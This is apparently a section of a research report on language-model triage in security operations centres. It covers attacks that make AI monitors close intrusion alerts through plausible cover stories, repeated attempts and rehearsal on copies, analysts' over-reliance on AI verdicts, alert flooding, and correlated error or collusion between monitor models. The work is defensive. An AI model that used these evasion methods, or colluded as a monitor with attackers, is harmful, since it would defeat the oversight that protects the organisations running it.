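Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. How serious this is depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an agent to run one harmful command can send many requests and needs only one to work. To hide an intrusion, however, the attacker has to get every alert closed, so each extra request creates another chance of discovery.

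### Removing the attacker's text

The most effective defence in these studies was to keep the attacker's words from the model altogether. Pasquini and colleagues built a system for this called AIOpsShield, which works as follows:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends the application requests with a unique marker in every field that an outsider can write.
2. The program searches the telemetry for the marker to find out where outsiders' text ends up.
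3. A language model writes a template for each type of record that contained the marker, identifying which part came from outside.
4. During operation, ordinary software matches new records to the templates and replaces the outside text with a neutral label, such as a numbered username.

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 50 login attempts failed for one username. People can still read the original records.

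The three test applications needed between 12 and 132 templates. None of the researchers' attacks succeeded when repeated against AIOpsShield, and they report that the agents did their normal work about as well as before. They did not design new attacks to get around AIOpsShield. An attacker could look for a field that the first step had missed, or for records too irregular to match a template. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender should usually find such gaps first, because the defender has the application's source code.

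AIOpsShield depends on the assumption that outsiders' text is rarely needed to diagnose a fault, but in security that text is often the evidence. If someone tries to inject commands into a database through a web address, the address contains the attack. If a label replaced the address, the model would have no way to check whether the rule that fired was right.

In the example of the stolen engineer's account, removing the typed reason for emergency access would block both injected instructions and cover stories, and the model would still have the login time, the account and the destination of the customer records. But the model would lose the reasons that honest engineers give during real outages, so it would probably escalate more harmless alerts. Removing the command line would be worse, because the model could no longer see what the intruder had told the program to do.

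## Plausible false explanations and repeated attempts

If a SOC leaves the typed reason for emergency access in the record, the triage model has to judge whether that reason is true. Newer models often recognise an instruction to close an alert, but a plausible false reason looks like an honest engineer's explanation.

### Why treating the text as data is not enough

A model can obey Canale's instruction to treat every field as untrusted data and still close the alert. An intruder's typed claim that an outage made emergency access necessary is evidence about the alert, which the model is supposed to weigh. Canale's prompt also included a warning that harmless activity often looks suspicious, with the example of on-call engineers using emergency access during incidents. The models need this warning to avoid false alarms, but it probably also makes the intruder's story more believable to them.

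In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an unchecked story should multiply the odds of an attack by

P(story|attack) / P(story|harmless)

Suppose the rest of the record implies a 30% chance of an attack, and 60% of honest engineers would cite a ticket in this situation. A model that assumes only 10% of intruders would cite one divides the odds of an attack by six, which lowers its estimate to about 7%. If every intruder cites a ticket, the estimate should instead rise to about 42%. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Intruders can easily write such an explanation, so it stops being evidence of innocence once they know it works.

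Looking up the cited ticket can again help distinguish honest citations from intruders' citations. Suppose a real ticket exists for 95% of honest citations and 5% of intruders' citations. If the chance of an attack was 42% before the lookup, finding no ticket raises it to about 93%, and finding one lowers it to about 4%.

### Records that could settle the stolen-account case

The useful records for checking an explanation are those the intruder cannot write. *NLLog* (2026), which describes a lightweight detector for SOCs, makes this distinction within a single log record. It assumes that an attacker can choose the values a program logs, such as file names, but not the fixed wording around them. To check a cover story, the model usually needs records from a different system.

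| Claim in the typed reason | Where to check it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance ticket covers the work | Ticket system | The stolen account may be able to open tickets, so the ticket should come from someone else and predate the login |
| The engineer is on call | On-call schedule | The claim may be true if the intruder chose the right night |
| The database is failing | Independent monitoring of the database | The intruder may have caused the fault |
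| The program is a health check | Register of approved programs, compared by file fingerprint | The register may be incomplete |
| The security team knows about the work | The security team's own messages | Few, unless the intruder controls those too |

Even a true claim is not enough unless it explains the suspicious act. A genuine ticket for database maintenance would explain the login, but not why customer records went to an address outside the company. To find that out, an analyst might have to phone the engineer, using a number from the staff directory rather than the ticket.

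Canale's models could not make most of these checks. The prompt included the account holder's on-call status but no list of tickets or incidents. In one story that Gemini 4 accepted, the activity was routine maintenance and the security on-call had been notified. The SOC would have known whether this was true, but the model had no access to that information.

Even a system that looks for contradictions may accept an unconfirmed explanation. In Tsegai and colleagues' email example, the Adversary correctly argued that the harmless logins were consistent with a mail program reconnecting. But a competent intruder would also write a cover story to fit the record, so consistency alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

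### Canale's adaptive attacker

Canale collected attack cases from three simulated two-day periods and kept the 46 that contained at least one attacker-written field. He first sent each case to the triage model without any added text. If the model closed a case at this stage, that case could not be used to test whether added text would make the model close it.

For every other case, the attacking model, flash-lite, wrote a string to add to the fields it controlled. It received only the verdict after each attempt. It could make up to eight attempts per case when flash-lite was also the triage model. Against Gemini 4 it could make up to four, and Canale's budget ran out after 28 cases. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

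| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Cases attacked | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tested |
| Within four attempts, with closing policy | 6 (22%) | 2 (8%) |
| Within eight attempts, with closing policy | 8 (30%) | Not tested |

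The successful strings were all cover stories. Flash-lite accepted a debugger whose file name said that reliability engineers had authorised it for an urgent fix. In other cases, it accepted a command line that resembled a health check and a justification that included a ticket number. None of the strings contained an order to the model, which is consistent with his test of fixed strings, where direct orders failed.

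The last two rows add a closing policy, a fixed rule outside the model that sets which alerts it may close. Here the rule required the model's stated confidence to be at least 0.9 and the risk score to be below 0.9, which roughly halved the attacker's successes. A false explanation can make the model more confident, but it does not lower the risk score, which the detectors calculate separately.

The model received each case as a single prompt, so these results count wrongful closures, which did not necessarily erase the attack. Against Canale's complete pipeline, where an attack usually had other alerts, the same attacker erased none of the seven attacks it targeted.

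### What eight attempts should have achieved

If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 63% of cases after four attempts (1 − 0.78⁴) and about 86% after eight. Flash-lite actually closed 37% after four attempts and 56% after eight. Later attempts therefore succeeded much less often than the first, although an attacker that learned from its failures should have done better than independent attempts would.

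The obvious explanation is that the first attempt succeeds on the easier cases and leaves the harder ones for later attempts. After the first attempt, 21 cases were left. The attacker succeeded in 4 of them over the next three attempts, and in 5 of the remaining 17 over the final four. In both groups of attempts, the success rate was only about 7% to 8% per attempt.

There may be cases in which the monitor would reject every story, but the results can be explained without them. If the monitor accepted almost any story in a fifth of the cases and 7% of stories in the rest, the attacker's success rate would be about 26% after one attempt, 40% after four and 55% after eight. These rates are close to the observed ones, and under these assumptions the attacker would eventually succeed in every case. The attacker was still succeeding in new cases when Canale stopped, so 56% is not the maximum success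 rate.

The gains from repeated attempts slow down in other fields too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which language models made many independent attempts at mathematics problems or at jailbreaks. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have fallen exponentially, which is much faster. An evaluator who extrapolates from the success rate on one attempt as if every case were equally hard will therefore overstate how much an attacker gains from more attempts.

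No retry succeeded against Gemini 4. The first attempt had failed in 20 cases, and three retries in each case also failed, for a total of 60 failed retries. If the retries were independent, their true success rate was probably below about 5%. They were not fully independent, because one model wrote all the false explanations and several concerned the same case.

Including the unprompted closures, 34 of 46 attacks (74%) ended up closed for flash-lite and 8 of 28 (29%) for Gemini 4. More than half of the flash-lite closures were ordinary mistakes that needed no attacker.

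### How much weight the numbers can bear

The samples are small. With 15 successes in 27 cases, the true eight-attempt rate for flash-lite could be anywhere from about 37% to 72%. The observed rate for Gemini 4 was 17%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. After four attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

The stories may also have contributed little to some of the successes. In the paired test with fixed strings, about 10% of verdicts changed between runs for unrelated reasons. Canale does not report a comparison in which the attacker added meaningless text, so it is hard to tell how many of Gemini 4's four closures were changes of this kind.

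However, the attacker was weak. Flash-lite is much less capable than Gemini 4, and it never received the triage model's reasons. A stronger model that had the victim's ticket format and staff names would probably write more convincing false explanations, and an intruder inside an engineer's account could look up both. The results for Gemini 4 are therefore better evidence that weak attacks often fail than that the model is safe.

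### What a real intruder learns from a failed attempt

In the experiment, the attacker faced no consequences when a false explanation failed, but in a working security operations center, a malicious verdict sends the alert to an analyst. Flash-lite called the activity malicious in 85% of attempts and Gemini 4 in 81%. Some of the other attempts led to a request for review, which also sends the alert to a person. If each attempt independently had an 85% chance of a malicious verdict, an intruder's chance of making three attempts without one would be about 0.3%.

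These percentages show that an intruder who retries against a live system leaves a record of failed explanations, which a simple rule could flag even if the model eventually accepted one. They do not prove that the explanations themselves raised suspicion, because Canale attacked only cases that the model had already kept open.

The first attempt is therefore the most relevant to a live intrusion. Adding the unprompted closures to the first-attempt successes gives 25 of 46 cases for flash-lite and 8 of 28 for Gemini 4. These totals slightly overstate what a real intruder would achieve, because the intruder would not know which cases needed no story, and added text can backfire, as some of Canale's fixed strings did.

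The intruder also has to work out what the verdict was. If the SOC locks the engineer's account, the intruder learns that something went wrong, but not whether the typed reason, the strange program or the transfer gave the attack away. The intruder also loses the account and needs another to try again. If only the session ends, the intruder is less certain that anything went wrong, because sessions also end when they expire or when engineers change their passwords.

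Silence is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the model closed the alert, that the alert is in a queue, or that an analyst is quietly watching. How much the intruder can infer depends on how quickly the SOC normally reacts. Canale's simulated human reviewers took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack, compared with 8.9 minutes for automatic containment. Twenty minutes of silence should therefore encourage an intruder only if the response is automatic.

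Defenders can reduce the feedback an intruder gets by delaying visible responses. If the intruder must wait for each response before trying again, eight failures take at least 71 minutes at the automatic system's median speed and almost four hours at the human median speed. But delay is dangerous while customer records are leaving the company. A SOC could block the outgoing transfer at once and postpone locking the account, which would reveal more to the intruder, though the intruder might then use the account for something else.

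Uniform responses avoid some of this trade-off. A company could end every emergency session after a fixed time and require a new login, whatever the triage model's verdict. It could also show the same error message for an expired session, a locked account and a blocked connection. An intruder could then learn nothing about the verdict from the end of a session. Honest engineers would have to log in more often during outages and would get less helpful error messages.

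Hiding the reasons for a verdict is easier, but it may not achieve much. In the BypassGym tests, telling the attacking models which checks had failed helped them only slightly, and the human competitors in the study by Nasr and colleagues broke every defence with limited feedback. An attacker can also collect feedback from several victims. If a false explanation fails at one company, the attacker may lose that intrusion but can use what it learned at the next company with the same product.

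### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who can query the same model privately can test false explanations on its own account, so the SOC sees only the final one. Flash-lite gave identical verdicts when Canale repeated a triage run, so an explanation that worked on an exact copy would probably work on the real system too. For such an attacker, the eight-attempt rate of 56% is a better estimate than the first-attempt rate of 22%.

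An exact copy would need the victim's prompt and context as well as the model. Canale tested a much less accurate rehearsal by replaying 227 strings, written against flash-lite and Gemini 4, to a small Qwen model he had trained for triage. After supervised training, the Qwen model closed 28% of prompts without the strings and 36% to 40% with them. After further reinforcement learning, it closed 15% without them and 13% to 21% with them. Strings written for one model therefore transferred only weakly to another.

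The attacker did better when allowed to choose the best string for each case. Among the 34 cases with such strings, the second version of the model closed 5 without added text and 11 with the most effective string. But this assumes the attacker knows in advance which string will work, and learning that would require access to the target or a good copy of it.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the full procedure on automated code review, where a language model reads a proposed change to a program and recommends whether to accept it. The proposed changes would have reintroduced 33 security flaws that open-source projects had already fixed. The reviewers were Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing product, each set up on a private copy of the project. A language model wrote a description to justify each change. When the reviewer rejected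 the change, the model read the objections and revised the description, up to ten times.

The reviewers accepted 15 of the 33 changes with the first description and 32 after revisions. Those 32 include 4 that they also accepted with only a neutral description. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. The researchers then submitted every accepted change five more times, and Claude Code accepted it again in 76% of these reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. A false description that works in an attacker's test can therefore still fail on an identical system, and a system with a different prompt would presumably reject more of these descriptions.

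Feedback clearly helped in this study. With the same number of reviews, resubmitting the same change or writing new descriptions without reading the objections succeeded far less often than revising in response to them. This differs from Canale's result, where later attempts did worse than the first. One likely reason is that the code reviewers explained their objections in detail, while Canale's attacker saw only one word. The Claude Code tests also used the same model as attacker and reviewer.

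Stock claims, such as statements that an expert had written the code, did badly again. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried 264 combinations of flaws and stock claims. Only one combination did better than neutral text, and it failed in every rerun. The reviewers often treated an appeal to authority as suspicious, whereas GPT-4o mini had accepted many such claims in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests.

CodeRabbit flagged only one change through all the revisions, because the code contained a dangerous operation that it detected whatever the description said. In code review, such an operation is like a record that the attacker cannot explain away. But in the other cases the reviewer also had the complete code and still accepted a false account of what the code did, and a triage model usually has less information than this.

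### Why reassuring text carries weight

Language models may examine reassuring statements less carefully than worrying ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in short C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a code-analysis program. They falsified some notes to state that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked (a false assurance), and others to state that a repaired function lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). The model could refute either kind by reading the function.

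The model deepseek-chat judged 75% of the vulnerable functions correctly when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in only 28%.

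A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move further in that direction, which can distort such comparisons. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

A = [P(safe|false assurance) − P(safe|true notes)] − [P(vulnerable|false alarm) − P(vulnerable|true notes)]

They calculated the first bracket on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. Across seven models not used to develop the measure, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The average *A* was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and *A* was positive for six of the seven models.

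False assurances might be harder to refute, because the reader has to show that something is missing. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each note individually. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error when told to look. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, since it refuted every false note for 36 of the 57 vulnerable functions, compared with 48 of the 57 repaired ones.

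A cover story is also an assurance that gives the model a reason to stop investigating, and Tsegai and colleagues had already found that models often close alerts before investigating enough. But a triage model might defer less to a typed reason than these models did to a tool, because Liu and Gao described the analysis program as exact in their prompt, while Canale told the model to distrust every field.

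The strength of the effect also varies greatly between models. In a separate test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, telling GPT-4o mini that a file was free of a particular kind of flaw reduced the share of vulnerable files it flagged from 97% to 4%. Before the reassurance, however, it had also flagged 97% of the repaired files, so it barely distinguished them from the vulnerable ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, fell only from 96% to 89%.

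Telling the model to be more sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao rewrote the assurances as claims that the model should verify, which raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 percentage points on the first set of functions. On new functions, the gain was about 7 points and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate call and then showing the auditing model which ones the code contradicted worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on new functions from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also have been due to chance.

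A SOC could check cover stories in a similar way. One model call would list the claims in the typed reason, ordinary software would look each one up, and the triage model would receive the results. This would be harder than checking code, because the evidence is spread across other systems and some claims have no record. In Liu and Gao's development tests, showing the model the refuted notes raised accuracy by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6. If triage works the same way, a model that sees the typed reason alongside a statement that the ticket it cites does not exist should do better than one that never sees the reason.

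## Overloaded analysts and their reliance on the model's verdict

A human analyst can catch the model's mistakes only by opening the alert and judging it independently of the model. Surveys suggest that analysts leave many alerts unopened. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, analysts missed far more malicious emails when an AI agent had wrongly cleared them.

### How many alerts nobody examines

Most figures on alert overload come from companies that sell products to reduce it. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 security professionals in February 2026. Antipov's *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026) reports that their organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% unaddressed. He warns that these figures are survey answers, not counts from working systems. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating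 Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a similar survey paid for by Crogl, and SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* covers one by Prophet Security; both companies sell AI for security operations centres (SOCs).

| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | Nearly 3,000 on average | 63% |
| Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% |
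| Prophet Security | About 500 in smaller companies, nearly 3,000 in larger ones | 40% |

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises a later Prophet Security survey in which the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, less than a fortieth of Crogl's figure. A few very large organisations can raise an average without affecting the median, and companies may also count different things as alerts.

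Crogl's numbers are hard to take literally. The average organisation had seven people to handle its alerts. If they investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts in an eight-hour day, each person handled about 229 and spent roughly two minutes on each. The university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study needed 9 to 18 minutes per alert. Either Crogl's respondents overestimated how many alerts they investigate, or many of those investigations are only a quick look.

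The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has surveyed SOCs for ten years, also with vendor sponsorship. Its *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, cites the 2025 survey for the claims that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and that two-thirds of teams can't keep up. Neither figure appears in the survey's own report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). The sponsored paper's arithmetic is more useful. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts takes 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts, while the most common SOC size in Crowley's report is around ten people.

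Many SOCs receive more alerts than they can examine properly, but the exact share they ignore is much less certain.

### Correct alerts on harmless activity

The best-known figure in this field, the 99% in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), is one analyst's estimate. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs reached through personal contacts. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors raise an overwhelming number of alerts. The sample can't support a general false-positive rate, and the interviews took place before SOCs used language models for triage.

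In the interviews, the analysts distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. One analyst described a rule for detecting database attacks that fired whenever a customer sold a "drop table," a piece of furniture whose name is also a database command that deletes data. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects what it was written to find, such as outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run.

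The false positives reported by the analyst who gave the 99% figure were probably mostly benign triggers. This may help explain why an earlier study (Kokulu et al., 2019) found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem. Better rules can reduce false alarms, but they help less with benign triggers, because an intruder may produce the same alert. For example, an engineer's emergency access at night is usually a benign trigger. An analyst who has closed 50 such alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, even when someone has stolen the account.

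A person can also receive a correct alert and do nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer. A new detection product caught the attackers' malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also switched off the product's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say SOCs often do this because frequent false positives have made them distrust their tools.

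Companies' own AI agents now add to the harmless activity that triggers alerts. Coding agents open command shells and read stored passwords, as an intruder might. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a vendor's review of about 16.9 million alerts, of which some 73,000 involved AI tools. The monthly number of alerts involving AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The vendor classified 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. These figures come from logs, which makes them better evidence than survey answers, though the vendor decided which alerts were noise.

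### Flooding the queue

An attacker can exploit analysts' overload by triggering more alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and examines 1,110 of them, or 37%, as in Vectra's survey. An intruder then triggers another 3,000. The analysts still have time for only 1,110, which is now 18.5% of the total. If they choose alerts at random and three of the alerts come from the intrusion itself, the chance that they examine at least one of those three falls from 75% to 46%.

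Analysts usually start with the alerts that look most serious, so the decoys have to look at least as serious as the real attack. A sudden doubling of the queue is also suspicious, and software can group thousands of similar alerts into one. But an attacker may cause a flood without trying. In ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, a single attacker's web scans produced 220 alerts. At the pace of the university analysts, these would take 33 to 66 hours to examine.

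A triage model is a good defence against crude flooding because it doesn't get tired. At the false-positive rate of Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA system, 3,000 harmless decoys would add only about 35 escalations. But AIDA achieved that rate on ordinary activity. If the decoys are real attacks on unimportant machines, an accurate model should escalate them, and they will fill the analysts' queue.

A flood can also have lasting effects on the SOC. In Prophet Security's first survey, 57% of companies suppressed detection rules to reduce the number of alerts. A SOC under this pressure might also let its triage model close more kinds of alert. Either change helps the attacker after the flood has ended. There is little public evidence on how often attackers do this deliberately.

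### How well analysts judge alerts without AI

Even when analysts open an alert, they may not understand it well enough to dispute a model's account. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe. Each analyst had 30 minutes for the same six cases, taken from their SOC's past alerts, and used their normal tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

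The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they also gave a valid explanation in only 22 (31% of all decisions and 37% of the correct ones). For example, 11 of the 12 analysts correctly dismissed alerts about a developer's network traffic, but only one could explain what had caused them. Some said afterwards that they had relied on what felt normal.

The 83% is less impressive given that an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%, because four of the six were harmless. In the two cases with a real threat, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24 and misjudged or skipped the other five.

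Many participants complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's list of devices. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against that list. Neither experience nor confidence predicted how well participants explained their decisions.

An analyst who explains a case poorly in writing may still understand it, especially when given only five minutes per case, and the results come from only one SOC. But an intruder who imitates normal work has a good chance against an analyst who relies on what feels normal. Such an analyst may also find it hard to reject a model's fluent explanation because they have no specific evidence against it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) similarly warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". In the survey, 79% of respondents used AI or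 machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

### Microsoft's trial

The most direct evidence on whether analysts catch an AI system's mistakes comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts had to classify every email as malicious or not. Bono divided them at random into three groups:

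- 52 analysts worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious first.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI system had been involved.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so he had to create errors to see how analysts would react to them. In each set of 25 emails, he planted one false "malicious" verdict and one false "not malicious" verdict. He gave each false verdict an explanation that did not obviously contradict the email. For example, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

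The following table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without AI on the same kinds of email.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' response | Saw the verdict | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Called it not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| False "malicious" | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | Called it not malicious | 46% | 17% |

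The last row matters most for security. Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of the 56 analysts who had the model's verdict and 9 of the 52 who worked without AI. The increase of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with AI spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without it, and their error rate on false "malicious" verdicts was only 6 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial had so few analysts that the true increase could be as large as about 25 points.

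Bono also calculated that analysts would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only those that the agent called malicious. This assumes that the agent makes no errors and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the gain is 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails that the agent has cleared, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The analysts in the trial read all 25 emails, so Bono estimated these gains from their results on the relevant part of the queue.

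### Why the analysts trusted the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when one's own judgement would have been better. The result for false "not malicious" verdicts fits this description, but the analysts were not careless. Bono had correctly told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time (19 of 20 in each set of emails).

The scoring also gave analysts good reason to follow the agent. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, with bonuses for the fastest and most accurate analysts. If the agent had cleared an email and the analyst had no other evidence, answering "not malicious" would earn 0.95 points on average, compared with 0.2 for "malicious". In practice, trusting the agent raised analysts' total scores. Those who saw its verdicts judged about four more harmless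 emails correctly per set (21% of 19), which earned them about four points, and lost about 1.2 points on the planted attack (29% of four points).

This becomes dangerous when an attacker can choose which emails the agent gets wrong. The 95% is an average over ordinary emails. If an attacker finds wording that the agent nearly always clears, the agent's verdict on those emails is nearly always wrong, but the analyst still sees a verdict from a system that is right 95% of the time. The analyst would have to recognise the attack independently to know when to distrust the verdict.

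General scepticism about AI may not be enough to keep analysts from being misled by it. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports on the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Of these, 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. The true numbers are probably higher, because people can only report the mistakes they noticed. An analyst who closed an attack alert on a model's advice and never heard of it again would not know to report the mistake.

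Analysts may also come to rely on tools that leave the decision to them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence and drafts reports, while the analyst makes the final decision. The researchers first used it for their own triage, then offered it to experienced analysts once they themselves felt comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. Their comfort may have been justified, but it came from working on the SOC's ordinary alerts, which are a poor test of what happens when an attacker tries to mislead the tool.

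### Should analysts skip what the model has cleared?

Bono recommends that analysts not review "not malicious" verdicts, and the product already worked this way at the time of the trial. He argues that analysts tend to agree with these verdicts, so reviewing them takes a lot of time for little added protection.

Bono's own figures suggest that the benefit can be significant. Suppose the agent correctly flags 80% of malicious emails. Analysts who see only those emails confirm 88% of them, so together they catch about 70% of attacks. If the analysts also read the emails that the agent cleared, they catch 54% of the attacks it missed, which raises the total to about 81%, but they have to read 25 emails instead of 5. Bono recognises that skipping cleared emails becomes more attractive as the agent gets better, and his recommendation is reasonable for an agent that misses almost nothing.

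An adaptive attacker changes this calculation because the agent's miss rate is no longer fixed. If the attacker can get a share *q* of attacks cleared, the share that the agent and analyst together miss is roughly

0.12 × (1 − *q*) + *m* × *q*

The 0.12 is the share of correctly flagged attacks that analysts in the trial still called harmless. The value of *m* is 1 if nobody reads the cleared emails and 0.46 if analysts read them alongside the agent's verdict. Analysts who worked without AI missed about 18% of attacks, whether the agent had flagged or cleared them.

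| Attacks the agent clears | Total missed if nobody reads cleared emails | Total missed if analysts see the verdict | Total missed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 29% | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| 54% | 60% | 30% | 18% |

The lower two rows use the shares of attack alerts that Gemini 4 and flash-lite had closed by the end of the attacker's first attempt in Canale's experiment. Those were security alerts, not emails, so the table is only an illustration, but it shows how much the results depend on the attacker. An analyst who skips the cleared emails misses little ordinary phishing. If the attacker can cause false verdicts, an analyst who sees the verdict while reviewing an email is a weak check, and one who skips the cleared emails can't catch the attacks among them.

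The 46% may be too low for such an attacker. The agent had originally classified the planted emails correctly, so they were probably easier than emails that would fool it. A successful attacker may also influence the agent's explanation, as happened in Pasquini and colleagues' tests.

It may also be too high, because the analysts came from outside Microsoft, didn't know its staff and couldn't phone anyone to check. A SOC's own analyst could ask the engineer about the emergency access, and would probably take more care with a database server than with one of 25 emails in a paid study.

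### Reviewing without seeing the verdict

If seeing a false verdict makes analysts miss more attacks, a SOC could hide the verdict until the analyst has decided. In the trial, that would move the miss rate from 46% back towards the 17% that analysts missed without AI. Suppose the model clears 29% of attacks, and the SOC escalates an alert when either the model or the analyst flags it as malicious. Analysts who see the verdict would miss 46% of the cleared attacks, or about 13% of all attacks. Analysts who don't see it would miss 17% of them, or about 5% of all attacks. This assumes that the attacks the model clears are no harder for people to detect, which may be too optimistic.

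The SOC would have to hide more than the label. Bono's agent put the emails it classified as malicious first, so an analyst who knew this could guess its verdict from an email's position. Showing only the "malicious" verdicts would not work either, because a missing verdict would show that the model had cleared the alert. The analyst also shouldn't start from a summary written by the model, because injected text easily distorted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

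Independent review takes time and can produce more false alarms. In Microsoft's trial, analysts working without AI wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% when they could see the agent's correct verdict. That is about 210 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless emails. An overloaded SOC could independently review only some of the alerts that its model would close.

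Showing analysts the model's verdict and evidence after they have recorded their own decision could reduce the extra false alarms. If the two disagree, a second analyst could review the case. The first analyst should also have to name the records that support closing the alert, since many analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues reached the right answer but couldn't justify it. None of the studies here tested this procedure, and the second analyst might simply side with the model.

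Hiding the model's verdict keeps it from influencing the analyst, but the attacker still can. The attacker's typed reason for emergency access is still in the record, and a person may believe it too. But an analyst who has not been told that the activity is harmless has more reason to look up the ticket or call the engineer.

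## Shared errors and collusion among AI monitors

A SOC without enough analysts to review the alerts a language model has closed might ask a second model to do it. This helps only if the second model catches attacks that the first one misses, and it may fail to for three reasons. Both models may find the same cases hard, which is called correlated error. The second model may be lenient towards text that resembles its own output, which matters if the intruder used a similar model to write a cover story. Or the second model may collude, knowingly helping the attacker against the organisation that runs it. Correlated error and leniency need no intent, and there is much more evidence for them than for collusion.

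### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose a SOC closes an alert only if two monitors both call it harmless. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attack alerts that the monitors miss, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same alerts. The probability that both miss an attack alert is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of attacks. If their errors have a correlation *r* of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 13.6%. Adding the second monitor then reduces misses by about a third instead of four-fifths.

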